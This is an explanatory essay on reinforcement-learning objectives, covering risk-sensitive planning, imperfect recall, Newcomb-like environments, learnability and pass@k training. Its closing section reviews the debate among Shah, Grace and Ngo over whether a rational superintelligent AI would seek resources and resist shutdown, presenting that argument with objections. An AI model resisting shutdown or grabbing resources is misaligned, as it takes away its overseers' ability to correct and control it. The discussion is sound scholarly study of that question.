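With a Markov reward, a best policy always exists, because the planner only has to compare the finitely many deterministic ones.

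A policy-level objective may have no maximum, in which case any policy a planner could return is worse than some other policy. For example, let p be the probability of choosing action L in some state, and let J(p) = p for p below 1 and J(1) = 0. Then 0.99 is better than 0.9, and 0.999 is better still, but always choosing L scores 0, the same as never choosing it.

This function is less contrived than it looks, because a simple instruction in temporal logic also produces it. Suppose the agent in the earlier room, which leaves with probability α at each step, is told to stay for at least one step and leave eventually. It stays at the first step with probability 1 − α. After that, it eventually leaves with probability 1 if α is above 0, and never leaves if α is 0. The score is therefore 1 − α for every α above 0, and 0 at α = 0. An agent with memory could score 1 by staying once and then leaving.

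The jump at α = 0 causes the trouble. Expected discounted return has no such jumps, as the room example showed. Temporal logic objectives and limit-average reward depend on the whole infinite future. If each step outside the room gives a reward of 1, the long-run average is 0 at α = 0 and 1 for every other α. *A Course in Dynamic Optimization* (2024) avoids such cases by assuming ergodic policies, under which the agent can get from any state to any other and doesn't move in a fixed cycle. The long-run average is then well defined and doesn't depend on where the agent starts. An agent that can never return to the room violates this assumption.

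An objective with a jump can still have a best policy. With limit-average reward alone, a finite environment always has a deterministic best policy. But adding a discounted reward can leave no best policy, even for agents with memory. Suppose the long-run average outside the room is worth 1, and the agent also gets a discounted reward for being inside, which totals 1 − 0.9ⁿ if it leaves after n steps. Leaving after 10 steps is worth 1.65 in total, and leaving after 50 is worth 1.995. Waiting longer before leaving is always better, but never leaving is worth only 1. The total is a function of the trajectory, so even an objective that averages utilities over trajectories, as the vNM theorem requires, may have no best policy.

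### When the current state is not enough

Suppose an agent wants to end with at least 10 points, and in the last state it can take either 3 points for certain or a gamble that gives 12 or 0 with equal probability.

| Points so far | Chance of reaching 10 with the sure 3 | Chance with the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ½ |
| 8 | 1 | ½ |

The agent should gamble if it has 0 points and take the sure 3 if it has 8, even though its state and options are the same in both cases. If it is equally likely to arrive with 0 or 8 points, any policy that depends only on the state succeeds half the time, but one that also depends on the score can succeed three quarters of the time.

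An agent that maximises its expected total can ignore the points it already holds, because they add the same amount to every option and so can't affect which is best. The gamble adds 6 points on average and the other option adds 3, so the agent gambles in both cases.

### Which functions of the return allow exact planning

Many objectives depend only on the return but aren't its average, such as the chance of reaching 10 points. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) identifies which of these a planner can optimise exactly by working backwards through the original states, in tasks of fixed length without discounting. The planner may keep the full probability distribution of future returns for each state, so it loses no information about them.

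They show that the objective must have two properties, one for each thing that happens to a future as planning works backward. If one future is better than another, the order must not reverse when both are mixed with the same third future, or when the same amount is added to both. The first requirement is essentially the vNM independence axiom, so a continuous objective that meets it must rank policies by the average of some function of the return. The second requirement excludes nearly all such functions. It excludes the chance of reaching 10, as the table shows. It also excludes the square root, because the cautious agent from earlier refused a gamble when it had nothing but accepted the same gamble when it had 100.

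Apart from the ordinary average, the only continuous objectives left are equivalent to

U(G) = (1/λ) log E[exp(λG)],

for some number λ other than 0. The agent avoids risk if λ is negative and seeks it if λ is positive. This objective works because exp(λ(past + future)) equals exp(λ past) times exp(λ future), so the past multiplies every option by the same positive number. With λ = −0.5, an even chance of 12 or nothing is worth 1.38, so the agent takes the sure 3. If it already has 8 points, the options are worth 9.38 and 11, and it makes the same choice.

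A planner that keeps the whole distribution of future returns can optimise only what ordinary dynamic programming can already optimise, but the distribution does help it evaluate a fixed policy. A planner can compute the variance of the return by passing back the average return and the average squared return together, but it generally needs the whole distribution to compute quantiles. The number of possible returns may grow exponentially with the number of steps, so in practice programs approximate the distribution with a fixed number of values. Marthe and colleagues prove that the resulting error grows at most with the square of the task's length.

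Discounting makes the exponential objective fail too, because it shrinks the future return inside the exponential. A planner can correct for this by using a different λ at each step, but then the best policy depends on the time step as well as the state.

### Keeping track of the total

The agent that wants 10 points can plan backwards if its state includes its score. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea, which goes back to earlier work on risk, by adding a number called the stock to the state. The stock starts at a value c₀ that the user chooses, and after each reward r it changes from c to (c + r)/γ.

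Dividing by γ accounts for discounting. Suppose the target is a discounted return of 10 and γ = 0.9, so the stock starts at −10. If the agent earns 1 at the first step, it is still 9 short. A reward of 1 at the next step adds only 0.9 to the original return, so the agent needs a discounted return of 9/0.9 = 10 from that step on, and the stock is (−10 + 1)/0.9 = −10 again.

For each pair of state and stock, the planner stores a distribution of future returns. It works backwards, choosing the action whose distribution of stock plus future return scores best. Ávila Pires and colleagues show that this method relies on two conditions:

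- If one plan is at least as good as another from every starting point, it must still be at least as good when chance picks the starting point.
- If one distribution of returns is at least as good as another, this must stay true when all returns in both are multiplied by γ.

The earlier objective of average return minus three times the variance breaks the condition about chance, for the same reason that it violates independence.

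A fixed threshold breaks the condition about γ. If the goal is a return above 10, a sure 11 is better than an even chance of 15 or nothing. Multiplying the returns by 0.9 turns the 11 into 9.9, which misses the threshold, and the 15 into 13.5, which still passes, so the gamble is now better. Putting the target into the initial stock fixes this, because the sum of stock and future return then only needs to be above 0, and multiplying the sum by γ doesn't change its sign.

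These conditions are enough for episodes of bounded length, but without that bound an agent can again wait forever. In an example from Ávila Pires and colleagues, an agent can either wait, which earns nothing, or collect a reward of 1 and finish. Its objective is only to get a return above 0. Collecting later is as good as collecting now, so waiting one more step never looks worse. A planner that breaks ties in favour of waiting produces an agent that waits forever and gets nothing, even if the planner started with the correct values. Ávila Pires and colleagues rule this out by requiring that a small change in the distribution of returns can change the score only by a proportionally small amount.

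| Goal | Bounded episodes, no discounting | Bounded episodes, discounting | Endless task, discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average return | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Smallest average distance from a target | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Highest chance of beating a target | Yes | Yes | Can fail |
| Smallest average squared distance from a target | Yes | Yes | No guarantee |
| Highest chance of beating a target by a fixed margin | Yes | No | No |

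The method can also maximise the average of the worst 10% of returns, a common measure of risk called conditional value-at-risk. For each level of return in a grid, the planner finds the policy with the smallest average shortfall below that level, then chooses the best combination of level and policy. The agent then has to keep the chosen level, even if a different one would look better halfway through.

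The stock lets a single agent follow many instructions. If each apple is worth 1 and there is no discounting, an agent trained to end as close to 0 as possible collects three apples when its stock starts at −3 and two when it starts at −2. Ávila Pires and colleagues also trained one agent to reach various requested scores in the video game Pong. However, the stock makes the planning problem much larger, because it can take a continuous range of values in every state.

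Some risk measures can be optimized without tracking a running total of rewards. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) applies the risk measure to single-step rewards, weighted by the occupancy measure. To maximize the average of the worst 10% of rewards, the planner fixes a level t and replaces each reward r below t with t − 10(t − r), and each reward above t with t. At t = 5, a reward of 7 counts as 5 and a reward of 4 counts as −5. The new reward is Markov, so the Bellman equation works for any fixed t, and the only added step is a search for the best t. The best policy can still be deterministic, because the objective is the maximum of many linear functions of the occupancy measure. It therefore peaks at a corner of the set of possible occupancy measures, and each corner corresponds to a deterministic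 policy.

### Combining rewards in other ways

Another approach keeps the states and rewards but replaces the sum. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Recursive Reward Aggregation* that the Bellman equation needs only a rule for updating a summary of the future when an earlier reward is added. If the summary is m and the earlier reward is r, the updated summary is r + γm for the discounted sum and the larger of r and γm for the discounted maximum.

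For some quantities, the planner needs a summary made of several numbers. For the average reward per step, the summary is a count and a sum. If the rewards are 2, 5 and 1, the planner works backward from the last one. The count and sum are 1 and 1, then 2 and 6, then 3 and 8, so the average is 8/3. The variance also requires the sum of squares.

This evaluates a given policy in a deterministic environment. Finding the best policy also requires that adding an earlier reward never reverse the ranking of two futures. The average reward can violate this condition. Suppose the agent can finish with a single reward of 4 or with three rewards of 3. The single reward has the higher average, but after an earlier reward of 0 the averages are 2 and 2.25, so the longer ending is better. The equation that Tang and colleagues give for the best policy assumes that some policy is best from every state, but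 no such policy exists in this example.

Planning can also go wrong when rewards are random. Suppose the objective is the highest reward, and the agent has just received 3 and will next receive 0 or 5 with equal probability. The highest reward is equally likely to be 3 or 5, so its average is 4. But a planner that averages the next reward first gets 2.5, and calculates the highest reward as 3. Tang and colleagues report that an early method made this mistake. They keep the whole distribution of summaries to evaluate policies correctly, and leave a full study of the random case to future work.

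In their experiments, the choice of rule changed how agents behaved. In a simulated moon landing, agents that maximised the discounted sum of rewards landed smoothly, while those that maximised the highest single reward used their thrusters aggressively and risked crashing. Agents that subtracted the variance from the sum stayed in the air until the mission ended, because both landing and crashing produce large rewards or penalties. In an investment test, the method's average Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, was 1.12, compared with 0.48 and 0.29 for two earlier methods. The new method's results varied widely across the five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.92.

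### A driver who cannot tell two exits apart

These guarantees can also fail for ordinary rewards if the agent doesn't know which state it is in. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives the standard example, the absent-minded driver. A driver's route home has two exits that look the same, and at each one the driver can't remember whether they have already passed the other. The reward is 0 for leaving at the first exit, 4 for leaving at the second, and 1 for driving past both.

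The driver's policy is a single number p, the probability of leaving at an exit. Its expected payoff is

J(p) = 0 × p + 4(1 − p)p + 1 × (1 − p)² = 1 + 2p − 3p².

The expected reward is highest at p = 1/3, where it equals 4/3. Never leaving gives a reward of 1 and always leaving gives 0, so the best policy is random even though the rewards are ordinary. When the agent sees the state, one action can be best every time it returns to that state. Here the right actions at the two exits differ, but the driver can't tell the exits apart and must use the same rule at both.

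Expected return is still linear in the occupancies, but the set of occupancies the driver can achieve is now a curve instead of a flat-sided solid. If the driver could toss a coin before setting off and commit to always leaving or never leaving, the expected return would be 0.5. Tossing a coin at each exit gives 1.25.

The example became known as a paradox. If the driver can't randomise and plans never to leave, the payoff is 1. But when they reach an exit, they think it equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving now seems to have an expected payoff of ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2. Futility Closet's *The Absent-Minded Driver’s Paradox* (2016) quotes the writer Leonard Wapner, who calls staying on the road and leaving "two contradictory optimal strategies". However, the figure of 2 depends on the driver leaving at this exit and driving past the other one, and a driver who always left would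 never reach the second exit.

Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that the considerations before and during the drive differ, but that there is no inconsistency. Under the best policy, the driver leaves with probability 1/3 at each exit. This driver always reaches the first exit and reaches the second with probability 2/3, so at any exit the chance that it is the first is 3/5. Leaving now yields 2/5 × 4 = 1.6 on average. Driving on yields 1 from the second exit and, if the driver follows the policy at the next exit, an average of 2 from the first. The average for driving on is therefore 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6 as well, so the driver has no reason to abandon the plan.

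### Environments that predict the policy

An environment can also respond to the policy itself, as in Newcomb's problem. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes an agent that can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. The opaque box holds $1 million if a predictor expected the agent to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. The predictor decides before the agent chooses.

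Let p be the probability that the agent takes only the opaque box, and suppose the predictor makes its prediction by running the agent's policy once. The expected payoff is then 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1. But for any fixed contents of the opaque box, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. An agent that holds the environment fixed when it compares actions, as in the Bellman equation, will therefore take both boxes and get $1,000.

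This payoff is linear in p, but small changes make it curved or put a jump in it. Suppose an agent hides in one of two rooms, and a searcher runs the agent's policy once and looks in the room it picks. If the agent picks the left room with probability p, it escapes with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest at p = ½. For a jump, suppose Newcomb's predictor fills the opaque box exactly when the agent's probability p of taking only that box is above ½. The payoff approaches $1,000,500 as p falls towards ½, but at p = ½ the box is empty and the payoff is $500. There is therefore no best policy, even though every reward is an ordinary sum of money.

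*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that learn the value of each action by trial and error in such environments. These agents can settle only on a ratifiable policy, one that chooses only actions that are optimal if the agent follows that policy. When the predictor runs the policy once, taking both boxes is ratifiable but taking only the opaque box isn't, so these agents can't settle on the policy that earns $1 million. Every environment that Bell and colleagues study has a ratifiable policy, but in some of them a learning agent normally can't converge to it, and so never settles on any policy.

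## What learning loses when the objective has no structure

A planner knows both the environment and the objective, but a learner has to find out about at least one of them by trial and error. Take an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, which has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 deterministic policies, and suppose the objective gives 1 to one of them and 0 to the rest. The learner can ask for the score of any policy, but a score of 0 rules out only that policy. If every policy is equally likely to be the right one, the search takes about 524,000 evaluations on average, and no algorithm can do better. With 20 states, it takes about 550 billion.

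Even this assumes that the learner can be told its exact score. Under a trajectory-level objective, each run gives an unbiased estimate of that score. The threshold objective gives a score of 1 if the agent's probability of picking L is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise, but each run shows only one choice. If the agent picks L in 5,020 of 10,000 runs, its true probability could easily be 0.499, which scores 0, or 0.501, which scores 1.

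### What a Markov reward adds

With a Markov reward, the returns of some policies determine the returns of others. In the two-choice example, LL, RR and RL have returns of 1, 1.8 and 0. Because J(LR) + J(RL) = J(LL) + J(RR), the return of LR must be 2.8, and the learner doesn't need to try it. With 10 states and 4 actions, the occupancy measures form a solid with at most 10 × 3 = 30 dimensions, and expected return is linear on it. A learner that knows the transition probabilities can therefore work out the return of every policy from the returns of 31 well-chosen policies.

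Rewards for single steps help further, because they show which choices earned the return. One run of LL and one of RR reveal all four rewards. The learner can also reuse its data, because what happens after action L in state A doesn't depend on why the agent chose L. A transition recorded under one policy therefore helps to evaluate all the others, and the learner has to study 40 state-action pairs instead of a million policies.

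*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) lists the known rates for learners that can query a simulator at any state and action. For discounted reward, the number of samples per state-action pair grows as 1/((1 − γ)³ε²), ignoring logarithmic factors, where γ is the discount factor and ε is how far the learned policy may fall short of the best one. Doubling the number of states doubles the number of pairs but squares the number of policies.

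Trajectory-level objectives keep only part of this advantage. Suppose the agent passes through ten states in a fixed order, and a trajectory scores 1 only if all ten actions are right. Even a learner that knows the environment perfectly still faces the million-policy search, because it can't tell from a score of 0 which action was wrong. An agent with this objective satisfies all four vNM axioms, so satisfying them doesn't guarantee that an objective is easy to learn.

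### Goals without a deadline

Theorists often ask whether an objective is PAC-learnable, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". This means that a learner can find a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples it needs may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know.

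*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that a formula in linear temporal logic is PAC-learnable exactly when a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it is true. "Stay upright for two steps" meets this condition, but "eventually reach the goal" and "never fall" don't.

Their main example has a starting state, a goal and a trap. One action leads to the goal with probability p, and the other leads to the trap with probability p. Otherwise, the agent stays where it is. The agent doesn't know which action is which. If it keeps choosing the right action, it eventually reaches the goal, however small p is. If it keeps choosing the wrong one, it never does. But until the agent has seen one transition to the goal or the trap, it can only guess. To be right with probability at least 1 − δ, whichever action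 leads to the goal, it needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) samples. This number grows without limit as p approaches 0.

The table takes δ = 0.1 and compares the goal with a discounted reward of 1 for reaching it, at γ = 0.9.

| p | Samples needed, at least | Loss from the wrong action, "eventually reach the goal" | Loss from the wrong action, discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 | 1 | 0.53 |
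| 0.01 | 161 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | 1,609 | 1 | 0.01 |

With discounting, the mistakes that are hardest to detect also matter least, because an event that takes a thousand steps to happen is worth almost nothing. Without it, a mistake lowers the objective by the same amount however rare the transition is. Yang and colleagues also found that existing learning algorithms needed more samples on this example as p fell from 0.1 to 0.001.

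*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes discounting the goal itself as a way to avoid the problem while keeping specifications expressive. But discounting changes the objective. At γ = 0.9, a guaranteed arrival after ten steps is worth 0.35, and an even chance of arriving after one step is worth 0.45. The agent therefore takes the gamble, even though the guaranteed route is better under the original goal. The same survey treats the general problem as unsolved.

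Another remedy is to assume that the learner knows a lower limit on the environment's nonzero transition probabilities, which tells it how long to wait before ruling out a rare event. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) extend this to learners that don't know the limit. Their algorithm works in stages. It first guesses a limit of ½, then halves the guess at each stage, along with the error and the chance of failure that it allows. If the true limit is 0.001, the guess is low enough from the tenth stage on. There are only finitely many deterministic policies, so the allowed error eventually becomes smaller than the gap between the best policies and the next best. The chances of failure add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.

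After some stage, then, the algorithm outputs only optimal policies, which is a stronger guarantee than scores that approach the best possible score. But the learner has no way to detect that stage, because when it occurs depends on the unknown probabilities. The result is consistent with the impossibility theorem, and it doesn't help an engineer decide when to stop training.

Wagner and colleagues give an algorithm for learning to visit some place infinitely often. It needs about 1/p + B/ε² samples per state-action pair, where p is a lower limit on certain transition probabilities and B is an upper limit on the average time before the agent settles into the part of the environment where it will stay. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid the 1/p term, which grows as these transitions become rarer. Suppose a robot's patrol passes a charging station with probability p on each lap. If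 p is 0.001, the robot will visit the station infinitely often, and if p is 0 it never will. The learner needs about a thousand laps to tell these cases apart. If the objective were instead the average number of visits per lap, confusing the two cases would change the result by only 0.001.

### Objectives that the early steps nearly settle

Temporal-logic objectives are hard to learn because the distant future can change a trajectory's score completely. A uniformly continuous objective rules this out, because for every ε > 0 there is a number of steps H such that any two trajectories with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) shows that every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable.

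The proof cuts each trajectory off after H steps and fills in the rest with an arbitrary fixed pattern, which changes its score by at most ε. The learner then treats each possible history as a separate state, with a single reward at step H. PAC algorithms already exist for ordinary fixed-length tasks like this one. If a program can compute the objective to any accuracy, the objective is uniformly continuous and the program can also compute H. The result covers reward machines and several discounted versions of temporal logic. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, though Yang and colleagues conjecture that it covers most learnable objectives in the literature.

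However, the paper's definition of learnable requires only a finite number of samples. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.01, H is 66. An environment with 10 states and 4 actions then has up to 40⁶⁶ histories, a number with 106 digits. If the rewards come from a reward machine with three internal states, and the learner knows the machine, it only has to track 30 combinations of environment state and machine state. Continuity therefore makes learning possible in principle, but in practice the learner still needs a short summary of the past.

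### Smooth functions of the occupancy measure

Many occupancy-level objectives, including common ones for exploration and imitation, are concave, meaning that a mixture of two occupancy measures scores at least as high as the average of their scores. Research on these objectives is called convex reinforcement learning when the agent minimises a loss, and concave utility reinforcement learning when it maximises a utility.

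Concavity helps because it ensures that a small change can improve any policy that isn't optimal. Suppose the current policy has occupancy m and the best policy has occupancy m*. Every point on the straight line between them is the occupancy of some stationary policy, and by concavity, moving a tenth of the way towards m* closes at least a tenth of the gap in score.

The learner, however, adjusts action probabilities or the weights of a neural network, and the score is usually not concave in those. In the earlier variant where R at A ends the episode, the chance of reaching B and choosing L there is pq, which is 0 when p and q are both 0 and 1 when both are 1, but only ¼ when both are ½. Researchers call the structure hidden convexity because it is present in the occupancies but not in the parameters the learner adjusts. The learner can take full advantage of it only if it can represent every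 policy. A neural network may be unable to make the small change to its policy that would improve the score.

To learn, an agent can replace the objective with a temporary reward. For each state and action, this reward is the rate at which the score rises with that pair's occupancy. Suppose the agent from the earlier example, which chooses once between two states and whose objective is to minimise the sum of squared occupancies, picks the left state with probability 0.8. Its occupancies are 0.72 for left and 0.18 for right, so the temporary rewards are −1.44 and −0.36. The right state has the higher reward, so the agent should go right more often. But if it fully optimised these rewards, it would always go right, and the next rewards would then favour going left. It has to change its policy in small steps and recalculate the rewards as it goes.

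*The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* points out that widely used actor-critic methods, which improve a policy in small steps using estimated values, already work this way. So they can handle any differentiable function of the occupancy measure about as well as they handle ordinary rewards. Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action under the best policy, needs changes because its equation assumes a fixed reward.

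In *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026) prove how much data such a method needs to reach an error of ε. An algorithm that collects new runs for every update needs a number of runs proportional to 1/ε⁴, so halving the error takes 16 times as many. An algorithm that reuses old runs needs a number proportional to 1/ε², so halving it takes four times as many, but ε here excludes an extra error that depends on which policies the learner can represent. Reusing runs is harder here than with a fixed reward, because the temporary reward depends on the current policy's occupancies and the old runs came from other policies. The second algorithm therefore works backwards through the stored transitions to estimate where the current policy would go.

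These rates depend on ε in the same way as those for ordinary rewards in comparable settings, so concavity makes up for much of what is lost without a fixed reward. But the rates require substantial assumptions: episodes have a fixed length, the transition probabilities follow a formula with known features and unknown coefficients, and the utility is concave and smooth. The temporary reward for each pair may also depend only on the occupancy of that pair or of a few others.

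The bound depends heavily on how smooth the objective is. Lin and colleagues add a small constant τ to each occupancy when they measure how evenly an agent spreads its visits, because the usual formula becomes infinitely steep when an occupancy is 0. Lowering τ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the bound for the first algorithm about 7,000-fold. A threshold objective has a jump, so the bound doesn't apply to it.

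Without concavity in the occupancies, small steps can lead to a poor policy. If p is the probability of L and the score is (p − 0.4)², a learner that starts at p = 0.3 moves down to 0 and scores 0.16, while p = 1 would score 0.36. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* studies agents that prepare for the worst case among several possible utilities. Its main guarantees are only that the learner approaches a point where small changes to its parameters bring no first-order improvement. In small environments with a known model, the learner can optimise the occupancies directly, and it can be guaranteed to reach the best policy when the cost is convex.

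### Learning for a few runs

The occupancy measure is an average over infinitely many runs, but people usually care about a limited number of them. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, cite a trading strategy that an investor can use only once and a robot that trains in simulation and then must work in the real world.

Suppose the security robot should check each of two doors once a night, but on each of its two rounds it tosses a coin to choose a door. Over many nights it visits both doors equally often, so it scores perfectly on an objective that only measures whether visits are split evenly on average. But on half of all nights it checks the same door twice.

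When an agent will be judged on only n runs, training it to optimise the average over infinitely many can make it perform worse. Mutti and colleagues prove an upper limit on this loss. The limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and grows with the length of an episode and the steepness of the objective. The difference between finitely and infinitely many runs matters for imitation, exploration, some kinds of risk aversion and learning diverse skills.

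They suggested that the difference would fade when runs never end. Santos and colleagues show that this isn't true in general. For strongly convex costs with discounting, the difference is at least proportional to how much the occupancies vary from run to run, divided by the number of runs. In their coin-toss example, the difference falls to 0.004 with a hundred runs.

An objective is trajectory-level if it scores each run separately and averages the scores. An objective that scores a batch of n runs as a whole also becomes trajectory-level if we treat the batch as one long trajectory. The learner then optimises the right quantity, but it may need memory and gets one score for the whole batch.

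### Staying close to a reference policy

Developers often train a language model to get high rewards without drifting far from an earlier version of itself, the reference policy. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and let π₀ be the reference policy. The objective is the penalised return from the discussion of planning, written for prompts and answers:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β E[log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x))],

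where β takes the place of the temperature τ. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if the two policies agree and positive otherwise.

Suppose one prompt has two possible answers, A with a reward of 1 and B with a reward of 0. The reference policy gives each with probability ½, and β = 1. As with L in the two-choice example, the best policy picks A with probability 0.73. It scores 0.62, compared with 0.5 for tossing a coin and 0.31 for always answering A. No trajectory-level objective can have a peak like this between two policies.

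This objective complicates learning only slightly. For each update, the learner can give every answer an adjusted reward, r − β log(π/π₀), and treat that reward as fixed. The logarithm changes with the policy, but the average effect of that change is 0 because probabilities always sum to 1. When the model answers A with probability 0.9, the adjusted rewards are 0.41 for A and 1.61 for B, so the update makes B more likely. At the best policy, both are 0.62, so the average update is 0.

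The learner can calculate the penalty from the two models' probabilities, without further human ratings or test results. The penalty also splits into a separate term for each step (a word or word fragment), because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its parts. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, note that such penalties often make training more stable. So an objective more general than a Markov reward can be easier to optimise if the extra term has enough structure.

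### Succeeding at least once in k attempts

When a program can check answers, as with computer code or formal proofs, a model can make several attempts and needs only one success. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. If the model solves a prompt with probability p on each attempt, its pass@k on that prompt is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose one policy solves each of two prompts with probability 0.5, while another solves the first with probability 1 and the second with probability 0.1.

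| Success rates | pass@1 | pass@2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1 and 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.595 |

The order reverses because a second attempt adds nothing on a prompt the model always solves. No trajectory-level objective for single attempts can rank policies by pass@2. Such an objective is linear in the two success rates, so if it scores (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally, it must give (0.5, 0.5) the same score. But pass@2 is 0.5 for the first two policies and 0.75 for the third. With a single prompt, such an objective can rank policies by pass@k, because a higher p always means a higher pass@k.

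For single attempts, pass@k is a concave function of the occupancy measure, so the method of temporary rewards applies. The temporary reward for a success is k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ on a prompt with success rate p. At k = 8, this is 3.8 for a prompt the model solves 10% of the time and 0.06 for one it solves 50% of the time. Training for pass@8 therefore concentrates on hard prompts. Raising a success rate from 0.5 to 1 increases pass@8 only from 0.996 to 1, so pass@8 is a poor objective for a model whose users see only one answer.

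The learner estimates p from a limited number of attempts. Putting that estimate into the formula gives a score that is too low on average, for the same reason that a few runs differ from infinitely many. If one of four attempts succeeds, the formula for pass@2 gives 1 − 0.75² = 0.44. Counting pairs of attempts removes the bias and uses each attempt in several pairs. Four attempts form six pairs, three of which contain the success, so the estimate is 0.5.

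Pass@k becomes trajectory-level again if we treat k attempts at the same prompt as one trajectory, which scores 1 if any attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise. But the whole group then shares one score, and a given attempt affects it only if all the others fail. With k = 8 and a success probability of 0.5 per attempt, that happens in one of every 128 groups on average.

With the larger trajectory, we also have to decide whether the model can see its earlier attempts. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, only one of which is right, and the model gets two attempts. If it always gives the same answer, it has a half chance of being right at least once. If it picks at random each time, the chance rises to three quarters. If it can see its first attempt, it can give the other answer next and is certain to be right once. Requiring independent attempts therefore rewards random answers, even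 though the model would do better by using its first attempt to choose its second.

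## Why "it maximises some objective" rules out no behaviour

If we know only that an agent maximises some objective, and that objective may be any function of the policy, we know nothing about what the agent will do. For any policy π*, we can define an objective J that is 1 for π* and 0 for every other policy, which makes π* the only optimal policy. A chess program that resigns on its first move maximises an objective of this kind, and so does one that wins every game.

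Even the smaller class of Markov rewards has the same problem. Any deterministic policy is optimal under a reward of +1 for choosing the policy's action in each state and −1 for choosing any other. In the two-choice example, RL came last under the original rewards. With +1 for R at A and for L at B, and −1 for the other two choices, the returns are 1.9 for RL, 0.1 for RR, −0.1 for LL and −1.9 for LR, so RL comes first.

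This reward can fail if the agent controls how long the episode lasts. Suppose the policy quits in the first state, which earns 1, but would work forever if it reached the next state. At γ = 0.9, an agent that keeps working in the first state misses that 1 but then earns a discounted total of 9, so quitting is not optimal. Giving 0 for following the policy and −1 for departing from it solves this, because no policy can then do better than 0.

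A policy that randomises can be optimal under a Markov reward only if some deterministic policy is also optimal. If every reward is 0, all policies are optimal. The penalised return from the discussion of planning can break this tie in favour of the randomising policy. If that policy is the reference policy and every reward is still 0, any departure from it lowers the penalised return.

All these constructions attach reward directly to actions, so the reward for taking R at A doesn't depend on where R leads. Such an objective only restates the policy, and we can't write it down until we know the behaviour.

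### From coherence to goals

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this freedom against a popular argument for expecting danger from advanced AI. The argument is that a superintelligent agent would be rational, so it would satisfy the vNM axioms and maximise expected utility. It would therefore seek resources and resist shutdown, since doing so helps with most goals. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) restates Shah's objection with a creature that only twitches on the floor. The creature maximises a utility function that gives 1 if it does what it actually does in each situation, and 0 otherwise. Yet nobody would say that it pursues a goal, and it poses no threat. So maximising expected utility can't by itself imply seeking resources.

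A robot that aimed to twitch as often as possible might well guard its power supply, but the robot in the example has no such aim. If its battery runs out, the utility function that fits its behaviour assigns a utility of 1 to stopping at that moment.

In the comments on Grace's essay, Shah accepts the argument for agents that care about fairly simple things, and doesn't claim that advanced AI will lack goals. But caring about something is an extra assumption, and the evidence for it has to come from outside the theory of rational choice. For example, developers may train a system on long tasks and reward it for the outcomes.

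Grace replies that Shah's objection is about logical implication, but the question is how likely each kind of behaviour is. An outsider can always find a utility function that fits an agent's behaviour, but that function may not match the agent's own preferences. Suppose an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, pays $2 more for a version with morning classes, and then saves $1 by accepting a deal that allows only evening visits. It now pays $6 for less than it had at $5. This exact sequence maximises some utility function. But if the assistant really values money and gym access, and weighs them differently in each comparison, both it and its developers have a reason to change how it chooses, and more consistent assistants may displace it.

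Grace expects such changes to leave an agent with tidier versions of the preferences it started with. An agent that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting one particular sequence of trades. It then wastes less and pursues its aims more effectively. It is unclear how strong this pressure is, and people still violate the axioms in Allais's example even after evolving for a very long time.

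The two largely agreed in the end. Pressure towards coherence may turn an agent that sometimes considers outcomes in its decisions into one that pursues them consistently, but it doesn't explain why an intelligent agent would care about outcomes at all.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, raised a different objection in the same discussion. He argued that nobody has explained what it means for a real agent to maximise expected utility. If we infer utilities from behaviour, every agent qualifies. If we look for them inside the agent, we need to know which internal features count as preferences, and the essay ends up defining preferences by behaviour. Ngo compared utility to the health points of a video game character, who dies when they reach 0. Health points have something to do with health, and one can prove theorems about them, but they would be little help in designing an artificial liver.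 Daniel Kokotajlo answered that a good theory of health points would still help doctors decide whom to treat first. Both points seem right, since a utility function may predict choices well without describing how the agent makes them.

### Choices that no utility over outcomes fits

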